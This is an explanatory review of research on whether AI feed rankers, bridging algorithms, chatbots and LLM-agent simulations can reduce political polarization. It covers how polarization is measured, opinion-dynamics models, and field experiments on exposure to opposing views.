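# Can AI Systems Be Reliably Optimized to Reduce Political Polarization?

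## What polarization means, how it is measured and where AI systems can act on it

Political polarization is the division of a society into opposing camps that disagree about policy, dislike each other, or both. In the United States, where much of the research comes from, dislike between Democrats and Republicans has grown for decades. AI systems already affect what each camp sees of the other. They order the posts in social media feeds, help select the fact-checking notes that appear under posts, and talk with people about politics. Their designers could try to make them reduce the hostility, and several research groups have tested experimentally whether that works.

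Showing people more of what the other side thinks can increase polarization, while moderated discussion may reduce it. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the opposing camp. Republicans who were offered the payment became more conservative than Republicans who were not, while Democrats showed no clear change. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 526 registered voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing five national issues in moderated small groups, with balanced briefings and experts to question. Their policy views drew closer together and their dislike of the opposing party fell.

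Both groups encountered opposing views, but the Twitter users read posts by politicians, media outlets and other public voices, while the voters in Dallas talked for days with a dozen or so ordinary people. So a designer cannot simply add opposing views to a system and expect hostility to fall. The studies also measured different outcomes, as Bail and colleagues mainly tracked opinions on policy, while Fishkin and colleagues tracked feelings toward the parties as well.

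### Disagreement, dislike, sorting and false beliefs

*Issue polarization* is the distance between the opposing camps' average opinions on policy. If Democrats average 8 and Republicans 3 on a 0-to-10 scale of support for a proposal, the distance is five points. *Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing camp, compared with feelings toward people in one's own. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to research that treats party membership as a social identity, which people often defend with little regard to particular policies.

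Issue polarization can grow without anyone changing their mind, through *partisan sorting*, in which people with similar opinions gather in the same party. If 100 voters are evenly divided over a tax, and each of two parties has 25 supporters and 25 opponents of it, the parties' average positions are identical. If all the supporters then move to one party and all the opponents to the other, the parties are as far apart as they can be on the tax, although the public is still evenly divided. An AI system could therefore raise issue polarization without changing anyone's opinion, just by helping people find the party that shares their opinions.

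*What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) measures sorting as the share of a country's variation in opinion that party support accounts for. In the tax example, that share rises from 0 to 100%. Across 143 real countries, the median was only 8.0% for anti-elite sentiment, the most sorted of five dimensions, and between 1.5% and 3.5% for the other four. Researchers have long disputed whether American voters have grown more extreme or only better sorted, and Erdogan and colleagues point out that both sides use the same survey data.

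People also misjudge how far apart the political camps are. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans six questions about environmentally conscious shopping, then asked them to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. The average Republican moderately favored green products, but Democrats guessed that the typical Republican opposed them. Republicans guessed Democrats' views much more accurately.

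These quantities can move in opposite directions at once. Suppose Democrats and Republicans spend a month discussing a proposal, with this invented result:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' average support (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| Republicans' average support (0–10) | 4 | 3 |
| Real distance between the parties | 3 | 5 |
| Distance that people believe exists | 9 | 6 |
| Average warmth toward the other party (0–100) | 20 | 30 |

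After the discussions, the participants disagree more, like each other better, and understand their disagreement much more accurately. The discussions therefore increased polarization by one measure and reduced it by the other two.

An experiment has produced a milder version of this. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had some participants talk with a chatbot that posed as a member of the opposing party and agreed with them on an issue. Compared with people whose chatbot posed as an agreeing member of their own party, these participants saw the gap between the parties as about a fifth smaller, but their own positions on the issue did not shift.

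### The feeling thermometer

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a survey question called the feeling thermometer. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, asks people to rate groups from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and higher ratings are more favorable. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that in live interviews, the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, while ratings of people's own party stayed fairly stable. People who fill in the questionnaire alone rate the opposing party six to eight points lower than those interviewed live, presumably because nobody is listening, so comparisons between years need to use the same interview method.

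Researchers usually subtract the rating of the opposing party (the *out-party*) from the rating of a person's own (the *in-party*) and treat the gap as the polarization score, as the University of Arizona does in its presentation of the election survey data. The subtraction discards something important. Take a person who rates her own party 75 and the other party 20, a gap of 55. After some intervention she gives ratings of 74 and 20.5, and the gap is now 53.5. It has fallen by 1.5 points:

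change in gap = change in own-party rating − change in other-party rating = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5

Two thirds of that fall comes from her liking her own party less, and the rest from her liking the other party half a point more. Anyone who saw only the final figure would probably attribute all of it to her growing friendlier toward her opponents.

In practice, a gap score can change even when feelings toward the other side do not. Dartmouth's *Voters’ Views of Their Own Party Shift After 2024 Election* (2024) reports that after the 2024 presidential election, neither camp changed its feelings toward the other, but Democrats viewed their own party 5% more negatively and Republicans viewed theirs 5% more positively. On a gap score, Democrats therefore became less polarized and Republicans more so.

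Kim and colleagues produced both kinds of narrowing on purpose. When the chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party who disagreed with them, the gap ended 3.12 points lower than in the comparison group, and 2.28 of those points came from participants cooling toward their own party. When it posed as a member of the other party who agreed with them, the gap ended 5.29 points lower, and 4.27 of those points came from participants warming toward the other side. The thermometer has other weaknesses. For example, people read the scale differently, as Kiesel and Amlani (2025) note in *Affective polarization in a word*. But reporting the two ratings separately takes no extra effort, and the gap is hard to interpret without them.

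### Reading an experimental result

Most of the useful evidence comes from randomized experiments. People who choose a calmer feed probably differ from people who choose an angry one, so researchers can learn little about a feed's effect by comparing them. When researchers assign feeds at random, these differences even out on average, and a gap between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the feed.

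*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, which lasted six months. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) or to one of five altered versions, which a browser extension produced in real time. Taken together, the altered feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.48 points.

To compare this effect with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome. The gap in the trial averaged about 40 points, with an SD of 35.07, so an effect of 1.48 points is 0.042 SD. If gaps followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 48th.

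An effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on which SD is used as the divisor. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot raised warmth toward the other party by 4.3 points, or 0.37 SD, which implies a divisor of about 12 points. That is plausible as the SD of before-and-after changes, but much too small for the SD of the ratings themselves, which was around 20 in a later study of theirs. Any comparison of the two SD figures should account for this difference.

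A *confidence interval* shows how precise an estimate is. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions of the experiment, usually by adding and subtracting about two standard errors from the estimate. Stray and colleagues had a standard error of 0.786 points on the thermometer gap, so the interval runs from a fall of 3.02 points to a rise of 0.06. Because it includes zero, the result on this measure alone just misses conventional statistical significance. Their main index, which adds a question about how comfortable people are having friends in each party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with an interval from just above zero to a fall of about 0.05. The effect is probably real and almost certainly small. It came about equally from warmer feelings toward the other party and cooler feelings toward one's own, though neither change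 is distinguishable from zero by itself.

### Where an AI system can act

Optimizing a system means searching its possible behaviors for the one that scores best on a chosen metric. AI systems can act on polarization in four places, and the possible behaviors and the metric differ in each.

In a social media feed the system is a *ranker*, the algorithm that decides which posts appear and in what order. It gives each candidate post a score and sorts by it, and optimizing means choosing what the score rewards. Platforms largely reward predicted engagement: clicks, comments, time spent watching. One of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested used a different score, built from classifiers that estimate the qualities of a text:

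score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

The bridging term averages constructive qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the subtracted terms cover qualities such as insult, moral outrage and alienation. The formula does not measure polarization. The researchers hypothesized that posts with a high score would reduce it, and they used surveys to test this.

A system can also select a few items for everyone to see, such as a note under a misleading post or a statement that sums up a public consultation. Community Notes, in which users of X write and rate fact-checking notes, and Polis, a tool for civic consultation, both identify items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Optimizing here means maximizing approval across the divide, which can conflict with maximizing total approval. For example, another ranker in the same trial used a language model to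 guess, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The lower guess became the post's score, and posts needed at least a 3 to qualify. A post with guesses of 3 and 3 would therefore qualify, while one with 5 and 2 would not, despite its higher total.

In a group discussion, an AI system can do part of a human moderator's job, such as drawing in quiet members or calming an argument, or it can mediate by drafting a statement that everyone might accept. It can vary when it speaks and what it proposes. It could be optimized to increase the share of members who endorse the draft, how evenly members share speaking time, or how much they warm to each other during the discussion. However, a bland enough draft might win every endorsement without changing members' opinions of each other.

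The fourth place is a conversation with one person. Lira Luttges and colleagues briefly instructed their chatbot to answer as a typical member of the opposing party, with no scripted positions, and measured warmth afterwards. They tested only this one design. Optimizing it would mean trying thousands of instructions, or training the model itself, and keeping whatever raised the warmth rating most. This could make the chatbot less accurate. The Republican chatbot was less favorable to green products than real Republicans are (3.08 against 3.73 on a five-point scale), but it still brought Democrats closer to the truth because their own guesses were further off. A chatbot that overstated Republicans' support for green products might well have produced more warmth.

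### What "reliably" requires

For a system to reduce polarization reliably, whoever deploys it should be able to predict the direction of its effect for different people and on different platforms. An average reduction in one trial does not establish this, because polarization can fall by 1.5 points on average while rising for many people. In the experiment by Bail and colleagues, the same kind of treatment hardened opinion in one party and had no clear effect in the other. The feed trial's results look more consistent, since the estimates for all five rankers pointed toward less polarization, although only two were clearly different from zero on their own.

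The effect also has to last. Among Democrats in the final study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, the gain in warmth fell from 0.46 SD right after the conversation to 0.05 SD a week later. Kim and colleagues surveyed their participants again after at least four weeks and found almost all the differences gone. Stray and colleagues argue that a feed has an advantage here because a platform can run the altered ranking indefinitely. That would maintain the effect while the ranking stays in place, which is a weaker result than a change that persists after the intervention ends.

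Strong optimization is a separate hazard. Any such system optimizes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want, and the harder it optimizes, the more it exploits differences between the two. In the feed trial, Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance in comments but dropped the idea when they found that their nuance classifier responded mostly to length. A ranker strongly optimized for that score would have filled the feed with long comments. The thermometer gap has a similar weakness, because a system could lower it by making people think less of their own party rather than by reconciling them with the other. None of the five rankers adjusted itself to reduce the gap, so their results come from weak optimization of a proxy and may not hold under much stronger optimization.

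Finally, the improvement should not bring unnoticed harms, so studies need to measure other outcomes too. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform, felt a meaningful connection there, or seen things that affected them badly. Across all the altered feeds, these experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Of the five rankers, the one that added news from reputable outlets had both the largest estimated reduction in polarization (0.044 SD) and the largest estimated harm to people's experience (0.068 SD).

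## Models of how opposing views soften or harden opinion

To predict whether a feed will soften or harden opinion, a designer needs a model of how people respond to what they see. Social scientists have several, and some predict opposite effects from the same message.

### Why the same message can soften or harden

One account is intergroup contact theory, in which people who meet members of a rival group tend to become less prejudiced against them. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) cites a large literature in support. Contact mainly affects feelings, so it could reduce affective polarization without changing opinions on policy.

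People also learn from arguments. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) reviews models in which a person's opinion is the balance of the arguments they hold for and against something. Someone who knows three arguments for a carbon tax and one against it should soften after hearing two new ones against. But suppose two mild supporters each know two arguments for the tax and one against, and have only the argument against in common. After they exchange arguments, each knows four for the tax and one against. Both now support it more strongly, though neither reasoned badly or disliked anyone.

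Psychologists call this shift among like-minded people *group polarization*. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1999) writes that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. On a scale from 0 to 8, a group with a median answer of 6 before discussion will usually settle on 7, and a group that started at 3 will usually settle on 2, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*. In *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, Sunstein (2007) attributes the shift to peer pressure as well as shared information. In a Colorado experiment he recounts there, conservatives who were slightly negative about a climate treaty strongly opposed it after discussion, while liberals, who already favored it, favored it more. The voters who deliberated in Dallas may have avoided this shift because they had moderators and balanced briefings.

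Motivated reasoning can harden opinion even when the information is balanced. People readily accept evidence for their own side and look for faults in the rest, so mixed evidence leaves them surer than before. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) base their model in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* on a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who found that people became more extreme after seeing identical, inconclusive evidence.

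Finally, opposing views can threaten a person's identity. Someone who takes an out-party message as an attack on their own group may move away from its position, however good its arguments. Modelers call this *repulsion*. With repulsion, the amount of contact between camps would be a poor measure of how well they get along. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark criticize earlier studies of online echo chambers for failing to separate hostile interactions from friendly ones.

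### Averaging, with and without bias

The simplest mathematical model leaves out bias and hostility. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbors', where neighbors are the people who influence them:

new opinion = (wx + s) / (w + d)

Here x is the person's opinion, from 0 (complete opposition to a proposal) to 1 (complete support), and w is the weight they give that opinion. The weights on the neighbors' opinions add up to d, and s is the sum of those opinions, each multiplied by its weight.

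Dandekar and colleagues proved that this rule can never increase total disagreement between connected people, even if nearly all their connections are within their own camp. They measured disagreement by squaring the difference between each connected pair's opinions, multiplying it by the strength of their connection, and adding up the results.

They then added bias. A neighbor at 0.4 offers 0.4 units of support for the proposal and 0.6 units of opposition. The person multiplies the support by x^b and the opposition by (1 − x)^b, where b is the strength of the bias:

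new opinion = (wx + x^b s) / (w + x^b s + (1 − x)^b (d − s))

When the bias b is 0, both multipliers equal 1 and the rule is DeGroot's. If a supporter at 0.8 gives weight 1 to her own opinion and weight 1 to a single neighbor at 0.4, she moves to the midpoint, 0.60. With b = 1 she moves only to about 0.78. With b = 2 she multiplies the neighbor's support (0.4) by 0.64 and opposition (0.6) by 0.04, which leaves 0.256 of support and 0.024 of opposition. Her new opinion is 1.056/1.28 = 0.825, so she favors the proposal more than before even though the neighbor leans against it. For this pair, her opinion hardens instead of softening once b exceeds about 1.29.

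The same supporter's new opinion depends on the neighbor's position as follows:

| Neighbor's opinion | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (evenly balanced) | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0.836 |
| 0.4 (leaning against) | 0.600 | 0.778 | 0.825 |
| 0 (wholly against) | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.769 |

In the model of biased assimilation, balanced information softens a person's opinion if she has no bias, doesn't change it at a bias level of b = 1, and hardens it at b = 2. *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation* (2019) sets out this pattern in general form. A wholly opposing neighbor, however, softens her opinion at every level of bias, because he offers nothing that she can count as support. So the model cannot explain why someone's opinion would harden after they read posts that oppose it completely. Explaining that requires something like repulsion, and *Opinion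 dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, lists later models that combine biased assimilation with a backfire mechanism.

Dandekar and colleagues also worked out where repeated exposure leads. They considered one person whose sources never change, with weights that add up to 1 and an average opinion s somewhere between the extremes. For any b other than 1, they defined a threshold:

x̂ = s^(1/(1−b)) / (s^(1/(1−b)) + (1 − s)^(1/(1−b)))

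If b is above 1, a person who starts above the threshold x̂ drifts to 1, and a person who starts below it drifts to 0. If b is below 1, everyone ends up at x̂. With s = 0.4 and b = 2, the threshold is 0.60, so the supporter at 0.8 hardens into complete support, while a supporter at 0.55 softens and eventually becomes a complete opponent. A feed that showed both the same posts could therefore have two large effects that nearly cancel in the average.

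### What changes when people influence each other

In a network the sources change their opinions too. Dandekar and colleagues analyzed two camps of equal size with mirrored opinions, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Everyone has the same bias, gives equal weight to each neighbor and gives no weight to their own previous opinion. Connections within a camp are h times as likely as connections across. The outcome depends on b and h:

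- If b is 1 or more, the camps move to opposite extremes.
- If b is below 2/(h + 1), they meet at 0.5.
- Anywhere between those values, they settle at a fixed distance from each other.

Suppose the bias b is 0.5. When h is 4, the camps that started at 0.7 and 0.3 move apart and settle at about 0.87 and 0.13. When h is 2, they reach agreement. A platform that lowered h by mixing the camps more thoroughly could therefore replace polarization with consensus, but only because the bias is moderate. At b = 1, the camps would reach the extremes at either value of h.

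Dandekar and colleagues conclude from this that *homophily*, the tendency to associate with similar people, cannot polarize a society without biased assimilation. This holds when people average their positions, but Banisch and Shamon describe an earlier model by Mäs and Flache in which it fails because people trade arguments instead. In that model, homophily is enough to polarize the population without any repulsion, for the same reason that the two supporters of the carbon tax hardened each other.

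A recommender can also polarize people who have no bias. Dandekar and colleagues modeled readers who own red and blue books. Their recommenders take random walks from a reader to one of her books, then to another owner of that book, then to one of that owner's books. If the recommender takes one walk and offers the book it reaches, a reader whose collection is 60% red gets a red book at most 60% of the time. If it takes a great many walks and offers the book it reaches most often, she always gets a red one. Her collection then grows redder even if she accepts red and blue offers equally readily. Both recommenders use the same data, and the polarization comes from always choosing the top-scoring item.

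### Simulations with language-model agents

Formulas like these ignore the wording of a message. Since 2023, researchers have also simulated social media with *agents*, language models instructed to behave like particular users. This lets them change everyone's feed at once and watch the effects build up, whereas a field trial usually changes the feeds of a small minority, whose friends go on posting as before.

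Törnberg and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate about one day of July 2020 under three different feeds, with 500 agents whose personas were based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. They measured contact between parties as cross-party interactions minus within-party interactions, divided by total interactions, which gives a scale from −1 (all within parties) to +1 (all across parties).

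| Posts ranked first | Toxicity | Comments | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular, from followed users | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| Most popular, from anyone | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| Most liked by the party opposed to the author's | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

Opening the feed to everyone increased both contact between parties and toxicity, apparently because agents responded to posts that upset them, which made those posts more visible. The bridging feed, which rewarded likes from the opposing party, produced more contact and less toxicity. About two thirds of its comments crossed party lines, compared with 15% in the feed that put popular posts from anyone first. Part of this improvement is built in, because the bridging feed selects posts that already appeal across parties. An automated classifier scored the toxicity, and no human checked the scores.

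A later simulation, in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), was much less encouraging. In it, 500 agents built their own network over 10,000 steps by posting, reposting and following each other. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed and half from popular posts by others. On the same −1 to +1 scale, applied to who followed whom, the network reached −0.84, so only about 8% of ties among the parties' supporters linked supporters of opposing parties.

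They then tried six changes, in more extreme forms than a commercial platform would be likely to accept:

- Putting the posts from strangers in chronological order spread attention more evenly, but strengthened the link between extreme partisanship and influence.
- Favoring posts with few reposts also spread attention, with no measurable effect on segregation.
- Boosting posts from the opposing party did little, because agents went on engaging with their own side.
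- Favoring posts that a classifier rated high on qualities such as empathy and reasoning weakened the link between extremity and influence, and moved the network from −0.84 to −0.74.
- Hiding follower and repost counts barely changed the network's structure, and neither did hiding users' biographies.

Even the improvement to −0.74 is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Larooij and Törnberg ran each version five times, and one run with the ordinary feed also came out at −0.74.

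They attribute this persistence to a feedback loop. Agents repost what fits their partisan reactions, reposts bring authors new followers, and the resulting network determines what agents see next. The four ranking changes affected only posts from strangers, not the half of the feed that the loop had built. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a related loop, in which a personalized ranking that rewards engagement leads users to more extreme news. Its experiments used hundreds of human participants, whose activity updated the rankings as they read.

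The segregation among the agents may come more from their instructions than from the platform. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, reran the same kind of simulation with different personas. Researchers had been turning survey answers into commands. A respondent who rated a group at 10 or below on the feeling thermometer became an agent instructed "You hate" that group. Before any interaction, these agents showed a thermometer gap 15 points wider than the real respondents'. Without the love and hate statements, the gap matched the survey, but the agents still followed almost nobody from the other party. When Michailidis and colleagues also removed the statements of party identity and past vote, cross-party ties approached the 21.5% found among American legislators on Twitter, but the thermometer gap was then too small. No version matched every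 benchmark. Larooij and Törnberg's weak results may therefore partly reflect agents too partisan for any feed to influence.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that simulated discussions often drift toward consensus when the language models have had alignment training, which makes them more agreeable than real users.

LLM agents differ in how they respond to a single opposing message. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) found that such a message moved agents further toward their own side in 27% of cases with a DeepSeek model, 31% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with GPT-4o-mini. Adding one dismissive sentence to a post about remote work cut the average shift toward the sender's view from 0.23 to 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the main simulations, recommending similar users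 or their posts raised the variance of opinion by 0.05 to 0.12 from a baseline of 0.64. Part of that increase came from agents seeing more posts, since it shrank when the researchers equalized the number.

Comparing a simulation with an experiment on people is a better test than judging whether it looks realistic. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, made this comparison for feeds with extra news. Adding news posts raised engagement with news among their 13,835 agents, as it had among people in an earlier study, and the gain per unit of added exposure was similar. Their largest effect came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed, which raised news from 1.1% of the agents' actions to 40.8%. The human study can't be used to check that result, and neither study shows whether agents' feelings toward the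 opposing party change as people's do.

### Estimating the response of real people

Measuring how biased real people are requires data from people, because a simulation takes the bias as an input. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the researcher chooses the bias parameter b. In an agent simulation, the language model and its instructions introduce a similar bias, although no one sets it as a number.

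Banisch and Shamon used a survey experiment in which people read arguments about six ways of generating electricity. Their model's bias parameter is not interchangeable with b. With moderate bias, the model explained the measured opinion changes better than earlier argument models did. It also reproduced the overall spread of opinion, as long as the simulated people steadily received random arguments from outside as well as arguments from each other.

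*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) simulates 50 users who each move toward mildly different opinions and away from very different ones. When users tolerated large differences, a feed that drew on about 80% of the population produced consensus. When they tolerated only small ones, the same feed split them into two groups at opposite extremes. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned in 2017 that showing people articles from the opposing perspective deepens polarization. The simulation supports his warning only for people who tolerate small differences.

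The researchers then measured how people recruited through Facebook responded to others' opinions. Participants mostly moved toward the opinions they saw, especially when the source seemed ideologically similar. There was only weak evidence that they moved away, and only when the disagreement was very large. When the researchers put these estimates into the simulation, exposing users to a wider range of opinions reduced polarization. But the participants had responded to single arguments in a survey, without the replies, insults and repeated exposure of a real feed.

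## Experiments that expose people to opposing views

In field experiments, researchers can change what people read or watch for weeks at a time, so participants can be exposed to opposing views repeatedly rather than through a single argument in a survey. In most of these experiments, researchers found no hardening of opinion. Bail and colleagues did find hardening in their Twitter experiment, but they gave many reasons not to generalize from it.

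### A month of opposing posts on Twitter

In October 2017, Bail and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The survey measured ideology by asking people to rate ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow the automated account. They told this group that the account would repost 24 messages a day, but didn't say that the messages would come from the other side. They also offered up to $18 more for weekly quizzes, which they used to check whether people were reading the messages.

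The offer made Republicans 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative on average than Republicans who received no offer. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.21 points. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both parties moved toward their own side, and the 0.10-point difference between their shifts has a standard error of about 0.05, so the evidence that they responded differently is only borderline significant.

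Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for the Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. Researchers calculate this kind of estimate by dividing the average effect of the offer by the share of people who complied. Of the 316 Republicans who received the offer, 181 followed the account throughout and only 53 answered everything:

0.12 ÷ (181/316) = 0.21

0.12 ÷ (53/316) = 0.72

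The published estimates, which adjust for other characteristics, are 0.19 and 0.60. They grow because the divisor shrinks, and would grow even if reading more posts had no additional effect. The larger one also assumes that the offer had no effect on people who followed the account but missed a question, which is hard to believe. The 0.12 estimate is safer, and the researchers call it their most cautious.

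Bail and colleagues measured how liberal or conservative people's policy views were, so the result does not show that Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. Prominent political figures are more polarized than ordinary voters, so people might respond differently to posts from their neighbors. Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. For example, they could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to more political content of any kind, or to hearing from more women and members of racial minorities. They also studied only frequent Twitter users who identified with a party, and paid them to look at posts they might otherwise have ignored.

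### Adding news from the other side

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) found that news on Facebook from outlets on the other political side slightly reduced hostility toward the opposing party, but it found no evidence that an outlet's slant changed political opinions.

Levy recruited 37,494 Americans in early 2018 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group was offered Facebook subscriptions to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times, another was offered subscriptions to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and the third received no offer. About half of those who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet without being paid to. Facebook's ranking algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

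About two months later, 17,635 people completed a final survey. The thermometer gap was 0.58 points smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. For people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.96 points. The gap had grown by 3.83 to 10.52 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included, so the 0.58-point difference equals about 5 to 15% of that growth. On a broader index of hostility, the effect was 0.03 SD, a little smaller than the estimate for the ranker that added reputable news in the six-month feed trial.

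These figures compare like-minded news outlets with opposing ones, so the same difference could appear if like-minded outlets raised hostility and opposing outlets had no effect. Comparisons with the people who received no offer suggest that the opposing outlets accounted for most of the difference, but Levy treats this cautiously because that group was more likely to finish the survey.

Facebook's ranker also weakened the treatment. Subscribers to opposing outlets saw substantially fewer of those outlets' posts than subscribers to like-minded outlets saw of theirs, probably because the ranker predicted less interest. Subscribers to opposing outlets were still willing to read the posts that reached them, and they visited the outlets' websites more often. A designer who adds opposing sources to an engagement-based feed should therefore check how many of those sources' posts reach people.

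The outlets in Levy's experiment were mostly mainstream, and more extreme ones might provoke people. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, tested this by assigning liberals to sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to sites such as Mother Jones. Every other day for twelve days, participants chose a political article on one of the sites and wrote a short reaction. Browsing records showed that they spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds on each article, or about 16 minutes for all six.

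The final survey covered 505 people in this group and 279 in a comparison group. Their opinions on the economy, climate change, immigration, guns and Donald Trump's presidency did not become more extreme, even among people with strong political identities. Those who read most diligently became slightly more moderate on guns. Feelings toward the opposing party did not worsen either, though Casas and colleagues had predicted they would.

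A few narrower measures showed signs of harm, but none of these effects remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants felt colder toward people who disagreed with them about immigration, for instance, and reported less understanding of those who disagreed about climate change. The effects were between 0.1 and 0.3 SD. The researchers compared feelings toward seven groups on three kinds of measure, and about one of these 21 comparisons should look significant by chance.

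The participants' written reactions help explain why exposure had so little effect. For five of the six sites, more than half the reactions were neutral or positive, and fewer than 10% of reactions to any site were uncivil. One Democrat reported "a new grain of respect for Trump" after reading an article by the conservative writer Ben Stein. Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that partisans judge the other side's media by inaccurate stereotypes because they rarely see it, so contact can improve their opinion.

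The study was too small to be conclusive. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about ±0.15 SD. Measuring each person's change reduces that margin, but the experiment could still easily have missed a shift of 0.11 SD, like the one among Republicans on Twitter, and it had almost no chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03 SD, like the one Levy found.

### Replacing one channel with another

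In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch CNN instead for a month. This is far more exposure than six articles provide.

The researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and little CNN, they told Picot in an interview for *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Everyone in the experiment had said they would watch CNN for money, and a random draw decided who received $15 an hour to do it. They withheld payment from anyone who failed quizzes about the programs. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the 763 participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives who normally watched about 14 hours of Fox in prime time each week. About 40% of them were in the paid group,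 which averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week from August 31 to September 25, 2020, or roughly 23 hours in total.

Three days after the payments stopped, these viewers were more supportive of voting by mail than the comparison group and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They considered COVID-19 a more important issue. Their views on policing, climate change and race stayed largely the same. They also rated Trump about three points lower on a feeling thermometer, but the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

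Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what they call *partisan coverage filtering*, in which each channel leaves out news that would hurt its own side. Fox had told its viewers little about Trump's handling of the pandemic, so much of what they saw on CNN was new to them. But CNN filtered its coverage too, giving much less attention than Fox to the agreements that normalized Israel's relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which Trump counted as an achievement. The viewers therefore moderated by hearing another partial account, and some of their new beliefs may have reflected CNN's slant.

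Lempinen reports that participants' trust in Trump fell but their trust in Biden did not rise, and that they came to view Fox less favorably but CNN no more favorably. A score that measures only the gap between their views of the two sides would not show that the gap shrank because they thought less of their own side. Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their former opinions.

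### Removing like-minded posts

A platform could also show users fewer posts from their own side, without adding opposing ones. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested this on thousands of consenting Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. They worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, which could not block the results and did not pay the academics.

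The ranker demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including nonpolitical posts. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest of the freed space. Uncivil content fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81% of people's feeds.

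Surveys of 23,377 participants showed no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD for all eight outcomes. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as strong ideologues or people with the most one-sided feeds, but none of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

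This is the most precise null result in the literature on exposure, but the treatment added very little political content from the other side. The average user in the comparison group saw 267 posts a day, about 55 of them from the other side. The average treated user saw 255, about 71 of them from the other side, which is 16 more. Only about 7% of what a typical American user sees on Facebook is political. If the same share of the extra posts was political, treated users saw about one more political post a day from the other side, compared with up to 24 in the Twitter experiment.

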